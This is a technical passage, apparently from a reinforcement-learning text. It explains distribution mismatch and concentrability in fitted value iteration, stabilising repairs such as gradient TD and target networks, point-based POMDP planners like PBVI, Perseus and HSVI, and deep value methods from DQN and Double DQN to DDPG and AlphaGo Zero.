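Even when learning converges, the values may be inaccurate in states that affect the policy. Singh and Yee's ε is the largest error over all states, but fitting minimises the average error over the training data. Suppose the data contain 10,000 equally common states, and the fitted values are wrong by 1 in one state and exact in the rest. The root-mean-square error is only 0.01, but if the error is an overestimate, the greedy policy may go straight to that state.

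Supervised learning theory assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as the training data. In reinforcement learning, the fitted values determine the policy, which determines the states the agent meets, so the distribution of those states can differ from that of the training data. Long and Han (2023) call this *distribution mismatch* in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*.

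Rémi Munos and Csaba Szepesvári's 2008 analysis of fitted value iteration, which alternates Bellman updates at sampled states with a new fit, handles the mismatch with a *concentrability* condition. Let μ be the distribution of the training states. For each number of steps m, c(m) is the largest factor by which any sequence of policies can make a state more likely after m steps than it is under μ. The concentrability coefficient C is a weighted average of these factors:

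C = (1−γ)² · Σₘ m · γᵐ⁻¹ · c(m), summing over m = 1, 2, …

If C is finite, then after many sweeps, and with enough samples, the root-mean-square loss over the agent's starting states is at most about

2γ/(1−γ)² · √C · ε

where ε is now the root-mean-square error that the approximator makes in fitting a Bellman update. This is the bound for repeated updates again, with an average error in place of the largest one and √C as the price of the exchange. In the example with 10,000 states, a policy that goes to the bad state and stays there makes it up to 10,000 times as likely as in the data. The square root is 100, which turns the average error of 0.01 back into the actual error of 1.

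The coefficient is small if the data covers every state a policy could reach, and it can be very large otherwise. In the 20-state combination lock, an agent that acts at random spends about one step in a million in the last state, while the best policy reaches it with certainty after 19 moves, so c(19) is about a million. A larger network does not help, because the information is missing from the data.

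Many variables make good coverage harder. The simplest way to keep C small is to require that no action makes any next state more than C times as likely as it is under μ. This nearly matches the bound on the transition density in Rust's random-grid algorithm. Bray's limit therefore applies, and C can stay polynomial in the number of variables only if most of them barely depend on the past. The definition with c(m) is somewhat weaker, because it concerns the states an agent can reach from its starting distribution. But if the controller can steer the robot arm into any one of its 10¹² cells, evenly spread data gives a c(m) of up to 10¹². Long and Han list a finite coefficient among the extra assumptions theorists have used to get meaningful results for nonlinear approximators.

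### Repairs and what they cost

The second state's value in the two-state example grew because the fit gave it 2.376 when both targets were 1.98. An approximator that only averages its targets cannot produce a value above the largest one. Geoffrey Gordon proved in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* (1995) that value iteration converges with a class of such approximators, including *k-nearest-neighbour*, which gives each state the average value of the k closest sampled states. It converges because averaging never increases the largest difference between two sets of targets, and the Bellman update shrinks that difference by a factor of γ. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's cells are also averagers, as is Rust's random Bellman operator. However, an averager cannot extrapolate a trend, so it needs samples near every state that matters, which brings back the curse of dimensionality when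 there are many variables.

Boyan and Moore gave up bootstrapping instead. Their Grow-Support algorithm starts with the goal and gradually adds states from which a simulated run of the current policy reaches the goal at the predicted cost. It uses that run's actual cost as the training value, so errors in its estimates cannot compound. It found near-optimal policies in every case they tested, often with less computation than value iteration. But it requires a simulator, and Boyan and Moore defined it only for deterministic problems. With random outcomes, it would need many runs to check each state.

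Other methods keep all three parts of the triad and change the update. Baird proposed following the full derivative of the squared prediction error, including the term that TD learning leaves out. This is stable, but it can learn slowly, and if outcomes are random it needs two independent samples of the next state to avoid a bias. *Gradient temporal-difference methods*, which Sutton, Hamid Maei and co-workers introduced in 2008 and 2009, need only one. They minimise the *projected Bellman error*, which is the distance between the current values and the values that a Bellman update followed by a fit would produce. One version adds a second set of weights, h, which learns to predict the error δ from the features x:

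w ← w + α · [ δ · x(s) − γ · x(s′) · (h·x(s)) ]

h ← h + β · [ δ − h·x(s) ] · x(s)

In the two-state example with equal updates and w = 1, ordinary TD raises the weight by an average of 0.47α per update. Once h settles at 0.188, the correction subtracts 0.558α, so the weight falls by 0.088α per update and converges to zero. This fall is about five times slower than the rise under ordinary TD. The correction also requires the designer to choose a second step size.

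Convergence does not guarantee a good answer. Suppose the second state gives a reward of 1 per step, so the true values are 99 and 100, and the first state receives 3% of the updates. The best fit under this weighting is w ≈ 50, which gives the second state about the right value. The projected Bellman error is zero at w ≈ 206, which gives the two states values of 206 and 413. Both gradient TD and ordinary TD converge to this solution. As the first state's share of updates approaches 4%, the solution goes to infinity.

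*Target networks*, which became common with deep learning, compute targets from a copy of the weights that changes only occasionally or slowly. This alone does not prevent divergence. The planner in the two-state example already kept its old weight fixed during each fit, and it diverged because the fits were poor. In Baird's example, keeping the copy fixed during each fit helps because eight weights can match seven targets exactly. The first complete fit sets every value to 11.88, the next sets them all to 11.76, and they keep shrinking by 1% per round, as they would in a table. Fengdi Che and co-workers proved in 2024 that combining a target network with a linear approximator that has more weights than data points ensures convergence in certain cases, such as when the data come from complete episodes, though neither guarantees it alone.

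When the approximator is too small for that, regularisation can restore stability by penalising large weights. In 2021, Shangtong Zhang and co-workers proved convergence for several off-policy algorithms that combine a linear approximator with such a penalty and a modified target network. In the original two-state example, adding ηw² to the squared error changes the growth factor from 5.94/5 to 5.94/(5+η), so any η above 0.94 stops the divergence. However, the penalty also changes the values the algorithm converges to. If the second state again gives a reward of 1 per step and both states are weighted equally, the true values are 99 and 100, but η = 1 gives 33 and 67, and η = 2 gives 1.9 and 3.8.

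## Hidden states and the curse of history, named in 2003

The failures in the last section can happen even when an agent sees its state. When the state is hidden, a table needs an entry for every possible history. Planners can avoid storing histories, but the usual method makes the value function a function over a continuous space. Computing that function exactly can take far more numbers than there are histories.

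### A belief in place of the history

In 1965, Karl Åström showed that an agent loses nothing by replacing its history with its belief, the probabilities it gives to the hidden states. Two histories that lead to the same belief call for the same action, however different they are. The agent doesn't need the full history to compute its belief either. Each new belief follows from the previous one, the latest action a and the latest observation o by Bayes' rule, which Spaan and Vlassis (2005), in *Perseus*, write as

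b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of reaching each state after the action. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states in which o is likely, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The *tiger problem*, which Anthony Cassandra, Leslie Kaelbling and Michael Littman introduced in 1994, is a standard small example. An agent faces two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives +10. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and correctly indicates the tiger's door with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the problem starts again with the tiger behind a random door. The problem has two hidden states, three actions and two observations.

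Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for each door and hears a growl on the left. The probability that the tiger is on the left becomes 0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85. A second growl on the left raises it to 0.97, whereas a growl on the right returns it to 0.5. The belief depends only on the difference between the number of growls heard on the left and on the right, so the 1,024 possible sequences in ten rounds of listening lead to just 11 beliefs.

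Most problems do not simplify this much, and the number of reachable beliefs can grow as fast as the number of histories. The belief is also continuous, even in the tiger problem, and has n − 1 dimensions when there are n states. Using beliefs therefore turns a POMDP into an MDP with a visible but continuous state. According to *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, robots can track beliefs over a million states in real time, but computing an optimal policy exactly appears infeasible beyond a few dozen states.

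### Plans as vectors

Edward Sondik showed in his 1971 thesis that the value function over beliefs has a simple shape. Consider a plan that specifies a first action and what to do after each possible observation. If the true state is s, the plan has some expected value α(s). An agent with belief b expects the average of these values, Σₛ α(s) · b(s), which is linear in b. The list of values α(s), one for each state, is an *alpha-vector*. With a fixed number of steps left, the agent should choose the best plan for its belief, so

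V(b) = max Σₛ α(s) · b(s), taking the maximum over all α in Γ

where Γ is the set of vectors. The graph of V therefore consists of flat pieces and is convex.

With one step left in the tiger problem, there are three plans. Let b be the probability that the tiger is on the left. Listening is worth −1 at every belief. Opening the right door is worth 10b − 100(1 − b) = 110b − 100, which exceeds −1 only when b is above 0.9. It takes two growls on the left to justify opening the right door.

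A longer plan consists of a first action and, for each observation, a plan for the remaining steps. Any combination is allowed, so in the worst case the number of vectors follows the recursion

|Γₜ| = |A| · |Γₜ₋₁|^|Ω|

where |A| is the number of actions and |Ω| the number of possible observations. For the tiger problem this is 3 · |Γₜ₋₁|²:

| Steps | Possible histories | Vectors before pruning |
|---|---|---|
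| 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 36 | 27 |
| 3 | 216 | 2,187 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 14,348,907 |
| 5 | 7,776 | about 6.2 × 10¹⁴ |

A four-step plan specifies one action for the start and one for each of the 2 + 4 + 8 possible sequences of one to three observations. With three actions to choose from in each of these 15 cases, there are 3¹⁵ possible plans. Each extra step multiplies the number of histories by six but more than squares the number of plans. At 20 steps, the discount horizon for γ = 0.95, the number of plans has about half a million digits.

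Most of these plans are useless. For example, one of the 27 two-step plans is to listen and then open the door the growl came from. With γ = 0.95, it is worth −80.3 wherever the tiger is, while listening twice is worth −1.95. A planner can delete such *dominated* vectors without changing V. But a vector may be dominated only by several others together, and checking for this requires solving a linear program with one variable per state and one constraint per vector. According to *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, careful pruning often reduces the growth to a single exponential in practice. This is enough to solve the tiger problem but not much larger ones.

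Complexity theory suggests that no exact method will work in general. Hsu, Lee and Rong cite two results in *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?* Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding an optimal policy for a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and theorists expect such problems to require more than polynomial time. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that the infinite-horizon problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every instance exactly, even with unlimited time. If the agent discounts future rewards, a planner can still approximate the optimal value to any accuracy by ignoring rewards beyond a distant horizon. These results, like the lower bounds for grids, concern the worst case.

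### One vector for each chosen belief

In *Point-based value iteration* (2003), Pineau, Gordon and Thrun distinguished two reasons why POMDP planners scaled badly. One was the curse of dimensionality, by which they meant that a problem with n states has a belief space of n − 1 dimensions. The other was "what we will call the curse of history". They compared exact value iteration to a breadth-first search that extends every history by one step at a time, and argued that in most problems the number of histories predicts the running time far better than the number of states does.

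Pineau and colleagues claim that the two curses can act independently, and the tiger problem supports this, since its two states are enough to produce 14 million vectors. They also point out that the curses are related, because a belief space with more dimensions has room for more distinct histories. Their main claim is that, for many real problems, the number of states is not an obstacle once a planner escapes the curse of history.

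Their algorithm, *point-based value iteration* (PBVI), plans for a finite set B of beliefs and keeps only the best vector for each. To update the vector for a belief b, the planner takes three steps:

1. For every action a and observation o, it projects each old vector α one step back in time: αₐₒ(s) = γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · P(o | s′, a) · α(s′).
2. For each pair of a and o, it keeps only the projection with the highest value at b. It adds these up over the observations and adds the expected immediate reward, which gives one vector for each action.
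3. It keeps the action whose vector has the highest value at b.

Suppose that b = 0.85 in the tiger problem and the old set contains the three one-step vectors. If the agent listens and hears another growl on the left, its best next action is to open the right-hand door. If it hears a growl on the right, its best next action is to listen again. The vector for this plan has the value 6.93 if the tiger is on the left and −16.06 if it is on the right, which averages to 3.48 at b. Opening a door immediately is worth −7.45 at best, so the planner keeps the vector for listening.

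The exact method needs all 27 combinations because different beliefs may require different continuations. Once b is fixed, the planner can choose the continuation for each observation separately, so it compares 18 projections without building the combinations. Each update leaves at most |B| vectors, so there are at most three if B consists of the beliefs 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85. The time for an update is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions, observations and beliefs.

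Each vector also gives a value for every belief outside B. Earlier methods that placed a grid over the belief space stored only the value at each grid point and had to interpolate between points. A vector also records the slope of the value function at its belief, so it remains a good estimate nearby as long as the same plan remains best.

### How far apart the beliefs can be

PBVI loses accuracy when the best plan for a belief outside B is one that the planner has discarded. Pineau and colleagues bound this loss using the distance between beliefs, which is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Let δ be the largest distance from any belief to its nearest neighbour in B.

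1. Let b′ be the belief where a single update loses most, and let b be its nearest neighbour in B. The planner kept the vector α, which is best at b, and missed α′, which is best at b′. The loss is at most (α′ − α) · b′.
2. At b, α is at least as good as α′, so (α′ − α) · b is zero or negative. Subtracting it from the loss therefore cannot make the result smaller, and the loss is at most (α′ − α) · (b′ − b).
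3. Every entry of a vector is a discounted sum of rewards, so two entries differ by at most (Rmax − Rmin)/(1−γ), where Rmax and Rmin are the largest and smallest rewards. The entries of b′ − b have a total size of at most δ. One update therefore loses at most (Rmax − Rmin)δ/(1−γ).
4. The next update adds the same loss to γ times the old one. These losses accumulate just as errors do in an MDP, which adds another factor of 1/(1−γ).

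The total error is at most

(Rmax − Rmin) · δ / (1−γ)²

The same proof works if δ covers only *reachable* beliefs, meaning those that some sequence of actions and observations can produce from the agent's initial belief. PBVI therefore alternates between updating its vectors and adding reachable beliefs. The 2003 version simulates each action once from every belief in B and adds the resulting belief furthest from those already in B. A later version adds the belief expected to reduce the error bound most, taking into account the probability of reaching it.

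### Laser tag

Pineau and colleagues introduced a test problem called Tag, in which a robot chases an opponent through a grid of 29 cells. The robot knows its own position but sees the opponent only when both are in the same cell. At each step the opponent moves away with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays put. The reward is −1 for each move, +10 for a successful tag, and −10 for a failed one. The two positions, plus the possibility that the robot has already tagged the opponent, give 870 states, about ten times as many as the usual test problems had. A single exact update could produce over 10²⁰ vectors before pruning.

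QMDP, a simpler planner, solves the MDP in which the state is visible and then averages the resulting Q-values over the belief. In effect, it assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step, so it never chooses an action just to gather information. On Tag, it catches the opponent in only 19% of runs, while PBVI catches it in every run.

Two other methods also plan for selected beliefs. Perseus, which Spaan and Vlassis first published in 2004, collects thousands of beliefs by acting at random. In each round, it picks a belief at random, computes a new vector for it, and checks which other beliefs the vector also improves. It then picks another from the beliefs not yet improved, and repeats this until the value of every belief has risen or stayed the same. A few vectors are often enough for the whole set, as on the Tag problem, where Perseus needed only 280 vectors for 10,000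 beliefs.

*Heuristic search value iteration* (HSVI), by Trey Smith and Reid Simmons, keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each belief. It starts at the initial belief, chooses the action with the highest upper bound, and follows the observation that contributes most to the gap between the bounds. When the remaining gap is small enough, it updates the bounds at the beliefs along this path in reverse order. It stops when the bounds at the initial belief are close, so the user knows how good the policy is for that problem.

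The table gives average discounted rewards and planning times collected in the 2006 paper *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*. The first three problems are mazes.

| Problem | States | PBVI | Perseus | HSVI | QMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger-grid | 33 | 2.27 (397 s) | 2.34 (104 s) | 2.35 (10,341 s) | 0.28 |
| Hallway | 57 | 0.51 (19 s) | 0.51 (35 s) | 0.52 (10,836 s) | 0.27 |
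| Hallway2 | 89 | 0.37 (6 s) | 0.35 (10 s) | 0.35 (10,010 s) | 0.11 |
| Tag | 870 | −6.75 (8,946 s) | −6.85 (3,076 s) | −6.37 (10,113 s) | −16.62 |

Every score for Perseus and HSVI lies within the margin of error of PBVI's, so the table does not show that any of the three finds better policies. The times come from different computers, so they are only roughly comparable. Spaan and Vlassis reported that Perseus clearly beat PBVI on Tag, scoring −6.17 against −9.18, but PBVI's score came from its 2003 version, which chose its beliefs less well.

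Pineau and colleagues also tested PBVI in a simulated nursing home, where a robot had to find a patient in one of two corridors or a room between them. The robot reached the entrance to the room, went in, and found nobody. It then returned to almost the same spot, but this time continued down the corridor because its belief had changed. Under QMDP, the robot stopped at the entrance when its belief was evenly divided between the three directions, and stayed there until the run ended.

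### The beliefs that matter

PBVI limits the number of vectors to the number of beliefs, but the error bound may require an enormous number of beliefs. On Tag, rewards range from −10 to 10 and γ is 0.95, so the bound is 8,000δ. Values can differ by at most 400, so the bound is informative only when δ is below 0.05. Covering the whole belief space this densely would take more than 10⁷⁰⁰ points, by a volume argument. The number of points needed is exponential in the number of states, which is exponential in the number of state variables.

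Experiments confirm that the choice of beliefs matters. PBVI's score on Tag did not improve when it chose beliefs uniformly at random from the whole space, even with more than 4,000. With carefully chosen reachable beliefs, it needed only 256.

Hsu and colleagues found that the reachable beliefs in Tag span at least 860 dimensions, which rules out the obvious explanation that they occupy just a few. They propose the *covering number* as a better measure, which is the smallest number of balls of radius δ that cover the reachable beliefs. Because the robot knows its own position, each belief spreads its probability over at most about 30 of the 870 states. The reachable beliefs therefore form a collection of roughly 29-dimensional pieces, one for each position of the robot, even though together they span almost every dimension.

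Hsu and colleagues prove that a planner can approximate the optimal value in time that grows with the square of the covering number. Their planner searches the tree of future beliefs to a limited depth. When it reaches a belief within δ of one it has already evaluated at the same level, it reuses the earlier belief's value instead of searching further. It therefore avoids repeating the search for histories that lead to similar beliefs, much as Kearns and colleagues' planner can merge identical states in its search tree.

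Several features of a problem make the covering number smaller. Accurate sensors concentrate each belief on a few states. Very poor sensors can also help, because they may leave beliefs so smooth that a few numbers can describe them. But the theory only partly explains the success on Tag. For δ = 0.05, Hsu and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit of about 10⁸⁵ balls, which is far below 10⁷⁰⁰ but still far above 256.

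One reason for the remaining difference is that a good policy visits only some of the reachable beliefs. Given a small set that covers the beliefs an optimal policy visits, a planner can approximate the optimal value well in polynomial time. But finding such a set is hard, and Hsu and colleagues show that approximating the optimal value is NP-hard even when one exists.

Discounting is another reason, because errors at beliefs many steps away matter less. *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (Smith and Simmons, 2005) proves an error bound that allows wider spacing there. With γ = 0.95, one version of the bound allows the spacing at a belief 20 steps away to be 1.7 times as wide as at the start. But the formula uses the square root of γ in place of γ, which makes the bound about four times as large for the same δ.

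### Larger problems

Planning times fell quickly. The 2003 version of PBVI took about 50 hours on Tag. In 2005, an improved HSVI solved it in less than a minute, and by 2007 a planner by Hsu and colleagues took under five seconds. Some of the speedup came from better programming. Smith and Simmons replaced a library that poorly handled vectors with many zeros, which alone made one type of update about 50 times faster. Their program also handled a problem with more than 100,000 states, in which a rover must decide which rocks are worth sampling.

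Later work on planners focused on choosing better beliefs. SARSOP, from 2008, uses upper and lower bounds to discard beliefs that an optimal policy would never visit. In *A Survey of Point-Based POMDP Solvers*, from about 2012, Shani, Pineau and Kaplow tested methods on problems with up to 12,545 states and concluded that no single method is best everywhere. Random exploration, which Perseus uses, can fail when the agent must take actions in a specific order to reach the goal, as in the combination lock. Another method explores by following the policy that would be best if the state were visible. It reaches rewarding beliefs quickly but never makes a detour to gather information.

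Pineau and colleagues report at the end of their 2003 paper that, once they had dealt with the histories, the number of states was the next obstacle, "contrary to our expectation". Every alpha-vector has an entry for each state, and the computation needed for an update grows with the square of the number of states. A few more sensors or joints to track on a robot can therefore make even a single vector impractical to compute. Pascal Poupart and Craig Boutilier reduced the vectors to a smaller set of numbers from which the rewards can still be predicted. Combined with point-based planning, their method handled a problem with 33 million states, but it works only on problems that compress well.

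David Silver and Joel Veness avoided the vectors with POMCP, a 2010 planner that represents the belief by a sample of possible states and runs Monte Carlo tree search over future histories. POMCP played a version of Pac-Man with hidden information and about 10⁵⁶ states. It plans only from the current belief, so it never has to list the states, but its search tree still grows exponentially with depth.

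All of these planners need the transition and observation probabilities, or at least a simulator. A learner with only its own experience can't apply Bayes' rule without first estimating a model, so it usually has to summarize the past another way, such as with the last few observations or the internal state of a recurrent network.

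## Deep value networks, from 2013

After the failures of the 1990s, most of the field went back to linear formulas with carefully chosen features, as Parr (2025) recalls in the lecture *DQN and Atari Games*. This changed in 2013 with deep networks and a method that Martin Riedmiller had tried on much smaller problems in 2005.

### Refitting the network to everything it has seen

In a neural network with several layers, almost every weight affects the value of almost every state, so an update for one state also changes the values of others. Riedmiller (2005), in *Neural Fitted Q Iteration*, blamed this interference for most of the slow and unreliable learning he had seen, with training typically taking tens of thousands of episodes.

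His remedy was to train the network on old experience along with the new. The learner stores all its transitions. In each round, it computes a Q-learning target for every stored transition, keeps these targets fixed, and trains the network on the whole set. It then computes new targets from the improved network and repeats the process.

Riedmiller tested this method on balancing a pole, using a network with only 56 weights. The training data came from 200 episodes of random actions, each lasting about six steps before the pole fell, for a total of about two minutes of real time. In all 50 repetitions, the resulting policy kept the pole up for the full five minutes of every test. With data from 50 episodes instead of 200, 23 of the 50 repetitions produced a policy that did so. The method also learned to drive a car up a steep hill, a task much like the one on which Boyan and Moore's network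 had diverged. Its best policies needed 28.7 steps on average, compared with 29.0 for a finely divided Q-table.

Both tasks have only two state variables. Fixed targets and a full refit do not guarantee convergence, as the two-state example showed. Each round also passes over all the stored data, which takes a lot of computation when there are millions of transitions.

### From pixels to values

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained networks to play seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console. Their *deep Q-network* (DQN) received only the screen image and the score. In 2015 the same DeepMind group published an improved version, which they tested on 49 games.

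The program shrinks each frame to 84 × 84 grey pixels and gives the network the last four frames, because a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. Some later versions use a recurrent network instead of stacking four frames. With 256 levels of grey, there are 256^(84×84×4), or about 10^67,970, possible inputs, while the 2015 network has about 1.7 million weights.

Nearly all of these images are noise that no game would display. Machado (2025), in the lecture slides *CMPUT 628 Deep RL*, cites an estimate of 10⁹ to 10¹¹ states for the game Breakout. At four bytes per value, a table of these states would take up at most 400 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. But an agent that receives only pixels is not told which images show the same situation, and in a table of images, changing a single pixel leads to a new, empty row. The network therefore has to learn which differences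 between images matter, as well as the value of each situation.

Its early layers help with the first task because they are *convolutional*, meaning they apply the same small filter at every position on the screen. A filter that responds to a ball in one corner responds to it everywhere, so the network does not need to learn about each position separately. The convolutional layers feed a layer of 512 hidden units, which feeds one output for each action. A single pass through the network computes the equivalent of a whole row of a Q-table.

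Training minimises the average of

L(θ) = [ r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) ]²

where θ are the current weights and θ⁻ is an older copy. In the 2015 version, the agent repeats these steps:

1. It takes the action with the highest Q-value, or occasionally a random one, and repeats it for four frames.
2. It stores the transition (s, a, r, s′) in a *replay memory*, which holds the most recent million.
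3. After every fourth action, it draws 32 transitions from the memory at random and takes one gradient step on their average loss.
4. It copies θ to θ⁻ at regular intervals, every 10,000 steps in the standard settings.

A full run of 200 million frames has 50 million actions and 12.5 million gradient steps, so the agent uses each transition about eight times. Each step takes the same amount of computation however much data there is, unlike in Riedmiller's method.

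The replay memory addresses two risks. Successive frames are nearly identical, so training on them in order would shift the network towards fitting the current screen and away from what it had learned elsewhere. Mnih and colleagues also describe a feedback loop between the policy and its training data. If the best action is currently to move left, most new data comes from the left side of the screen. When the best action changes, the data changes too, and the weights can oscillate or diverge. Sampling at random from a million stored transitions mixes data from many past policies. The drawback is that learning becomes more off-policy.

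The 2015 version added the older copy θ⁻, called the *target network*. Without it, raising one value can immediately raise the target for the same value. However, its old weights give outdated targets. In *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), copying the weights a tenth as often reduced DQN's score on a set of miniature Atari games by 23%. A variant that trained on transitions more selectively lost only 2%.

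DQN also replaces every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training, so that the same step size works for all games. The agent then cannot distinguish large rewards from small ones.

Parr reproduces scores from short training runs in which DeepMind removed the replay memory, the target network or both:

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
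| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Replay helped more than the target network in every game except Seaquest, and using both always worked best. In Breakout, the same learning rule scored about 100 times as much with both as with neither.

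The 2013 network beat all earlier learning methods on six of its seven games and a human expert on three. For the 49 games, DeepMind set the score of random play to 0% and that of a professional games tester to 100%. The 2015 network's median score was 93.5%, with 1,327% in Breakout and 0% in Montezuma's Revenge. Montezuma's Revenge gives no reward until the player has completed a long sequence of precise moves, so random exploration fails as it does on the combination lock. In 2020, another DeepMind program passed the human benchmark on all 57 games of an enlarged set. According to *Learning to Play*, it used a meta-controller to adapt its learning to each game.

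### How much DQN overestimates

Thrun and Schwartz had predicted in 1993 that the maximum in Q-learning's target would make value estimates too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) tested this on DQN by comparing its estimates with the discounted rewards its final policy collected. The estimates were too high in all 49 games, though sometimes only slightly. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, they grew so large that the paper plotted them on a logarithmic scale, and scores fell as the estimates began to climb.

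The games are deterministic and the network is flexible, so noise and a poor choice of formula could not be the whole explanation. The 1993 analysis had assumed independent random errors. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that errors from any source are enough. If m actions are equally good and their errors add up to zero but have a mean square of C, then the largest estimate is too high by at least

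√( C / (m−1) )

With four actions and C = 1, this is 0.58. A more flexible approximator can increase the overestimation. In one example, a degree-9 polynomial passed exactly through all the sampled values but overestimated more than a degree-6 polynomial, because it deviated further from the true values between the samples.

Their remedy, *Double DQN*, changes only the target:

r + γ · Q(s′, argmaxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ); θ⁻)

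Double DQN selects an action with the current network and evaluates it with the target network. Suppose the current network gives four actions the values 3, 4, 1 and 8, and the target network gives them 3, 7, 2 and 6. DQN would use the target network's maximum, 7. Double DQN selects the fourth action, which has the highest value in the current network, and uses the target network's value for it, 6. If the two networks' errors were independent, the target network would be no more likely to overestimate an action because the current network did, and the bias would vanish when the actions are equally good. In practice the target network is a recent copy of the current one, so the correction is partial and is weakest just after each copy.

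With DQN's settings unchanged, the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7% and the mean from 241% to 330%. The score on Road Runner rose from 233% to 617%. Scores fell on some games, including Centipede, where the score dropped from 63% to 21%.

A second test started each game from a position in a human expert's play, to check that the agents had not just memorised a sequence of moves. DQN's median score on this test was 47.5%. Double DQN's was 88.4%, rising to 116.7% after tuning that included copying the target network a third as often. The second test also allowed longer games, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of the first, but I think they better reflect what the 2015 network had learned.

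### How often the deadly triad strikes

DQN combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, yet it usually works. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) ran 336 variants of DQN on 57 games, three times each, for more than 57,000 runs in total. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. They counted a run as *soft divergence* if any estimate exceeded that limit.

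Soft divergence was common, but in no run did the estimates grow until they overflowed. In many runs they quickly rose above a million, then fell back below 100. The runs were fairly short, at 20 million frames, so they don't rule out divergence later in training. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in the two-state example by adding a second adjustable number to its formula. The values first grew as before, then converged to zero.

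How often training diverged depended heavily on how the agent computed its targets. Plain Q-learning, with no target network, diverged softly in 61% of runs. Correcting only the overestimation lowered this to 33%. The variants with a target network were the most stable, and double Q-learning with a target network diverged softly in around 10% of runs at every network size.

Changing each part of the triad gave these results:

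- **Bootstrapping.** An agent can add up the actual rewards of n steps before it uses an estimate. With plain Q-learning, raising n from 1 to 10 cut soft divergence from 94% of runs to 21%. The two-state example suggests why. The growth factor per sweep is 6γⁿ/5, so with γ = 0.99 the weight grows by 18.8% when n = 1 and by 8.5% when n = 10, and it shrinks once n reaches 19.
- **Off-policy data.** Sampling transitions with large errors more often moves the training data further from the policy's own states. Heavy use of this raised soft divergence from 52% to 77% for plain Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for Double Q-learning.
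- **Function approximation.** Van Hasselt and colleagues expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less. For plain Q-learning the opposite happened, with 53% for the smallest network and 67% for larger ones.

Agents with unrealistic value estimates usually played badly. But some plain Q-learning agents with estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well, presumably because they still ranked the actions roughly correctly, and the larger networks achieved the best scores despite their instability. The best setting combined plain Q-learning with ten-step returns and a large network. So in these experiments the triad mostly caused temporary errors that sometimes hurt performance, and a designer could reduce them without removing any of the triad's three parts.

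### When the actions are continuous

A network with one output per action is practical only when there are few actions. The robot arm has six continuous torques, and allowing ten settings for each would require a million outputs. An agent that treated these settings as unrelated would learn nothing about one torque from experience with a slightly different one.

The action can be an input to the network instead, as in Riedmiller's method. The network then gives a value for any torque, but every update has to find the maximum over a six-dimensional space, and with a table row there is nothing left to scan. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) avoids this search by training a second network to output the action. The *critic* Q(s, a) estimates values, and the *actor* π(s) proposes an action. The critic's target becomes

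r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

where both networks on the right are slowly changing copies. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), which uses the same algorithm, gives the actor's loss as −Q(s, π(s)), averaged over stored states. The actor therefore follows the slope of the critic. If the critic's estimate for a single torque a is 5 − (a − 0.6)² and the actor currently outputs 0.2, the slope there is 0.8, and a step of size 0.1 would move the output to 0.28. Repeated steps bring it close to 0.6. This costs about as much as a few passes through the networks, however many torques there are.

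The algorithm, called DDPG, learned more than 20 simulated control tasks. Its actor follows the slope of the critic's estimates only to the nearest peak, so it may miss a higher one elsewhere. A narrow peak in an otherwise flat function is as hard to find as it was for Yudin and Nemirovsky. Training also pushes the actor toward actions that the critic overrates. In 2018 Scott Fujimoto and co-workers measured this bias and reduced it by training two critics and using the lower estimate.

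Other actor-critic methods, such as PPO, use the value network only to judge whether an action turned out better than expected, and adjust the policy's probabilities directly. According to Parr, PPO was the most popular deep reinforcement learning method in late 2025.

### Search on top of an approximate value

Kearns and colleagues had suggested ending a search tree with estimated values instead of zeros. AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and co-workers at DeepMind presented in 2017, does this for Go, a game with about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. One network takes a position and outputs both an estimate of who will win and a probability for each move. Before it plays a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations:

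1. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly selects the move with the largest sum of average value and bonus. The bonus is high for moves that the network considers likely and the search has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it asks the network for a value and move probabilities.
3. It includes this value in the average of every move on the path.

The program then plays the move its search tried most often. In the early moves of training games, it instead samples a move in proportion to how often the search tried each one. The network also trains on the search results, learning to predict how often the search tried each move. Its value output learns to predict the final result of the game. This target doesn't depend on any other estimate, so the value output is trained without bootstrapping and avoids the deadly triad.

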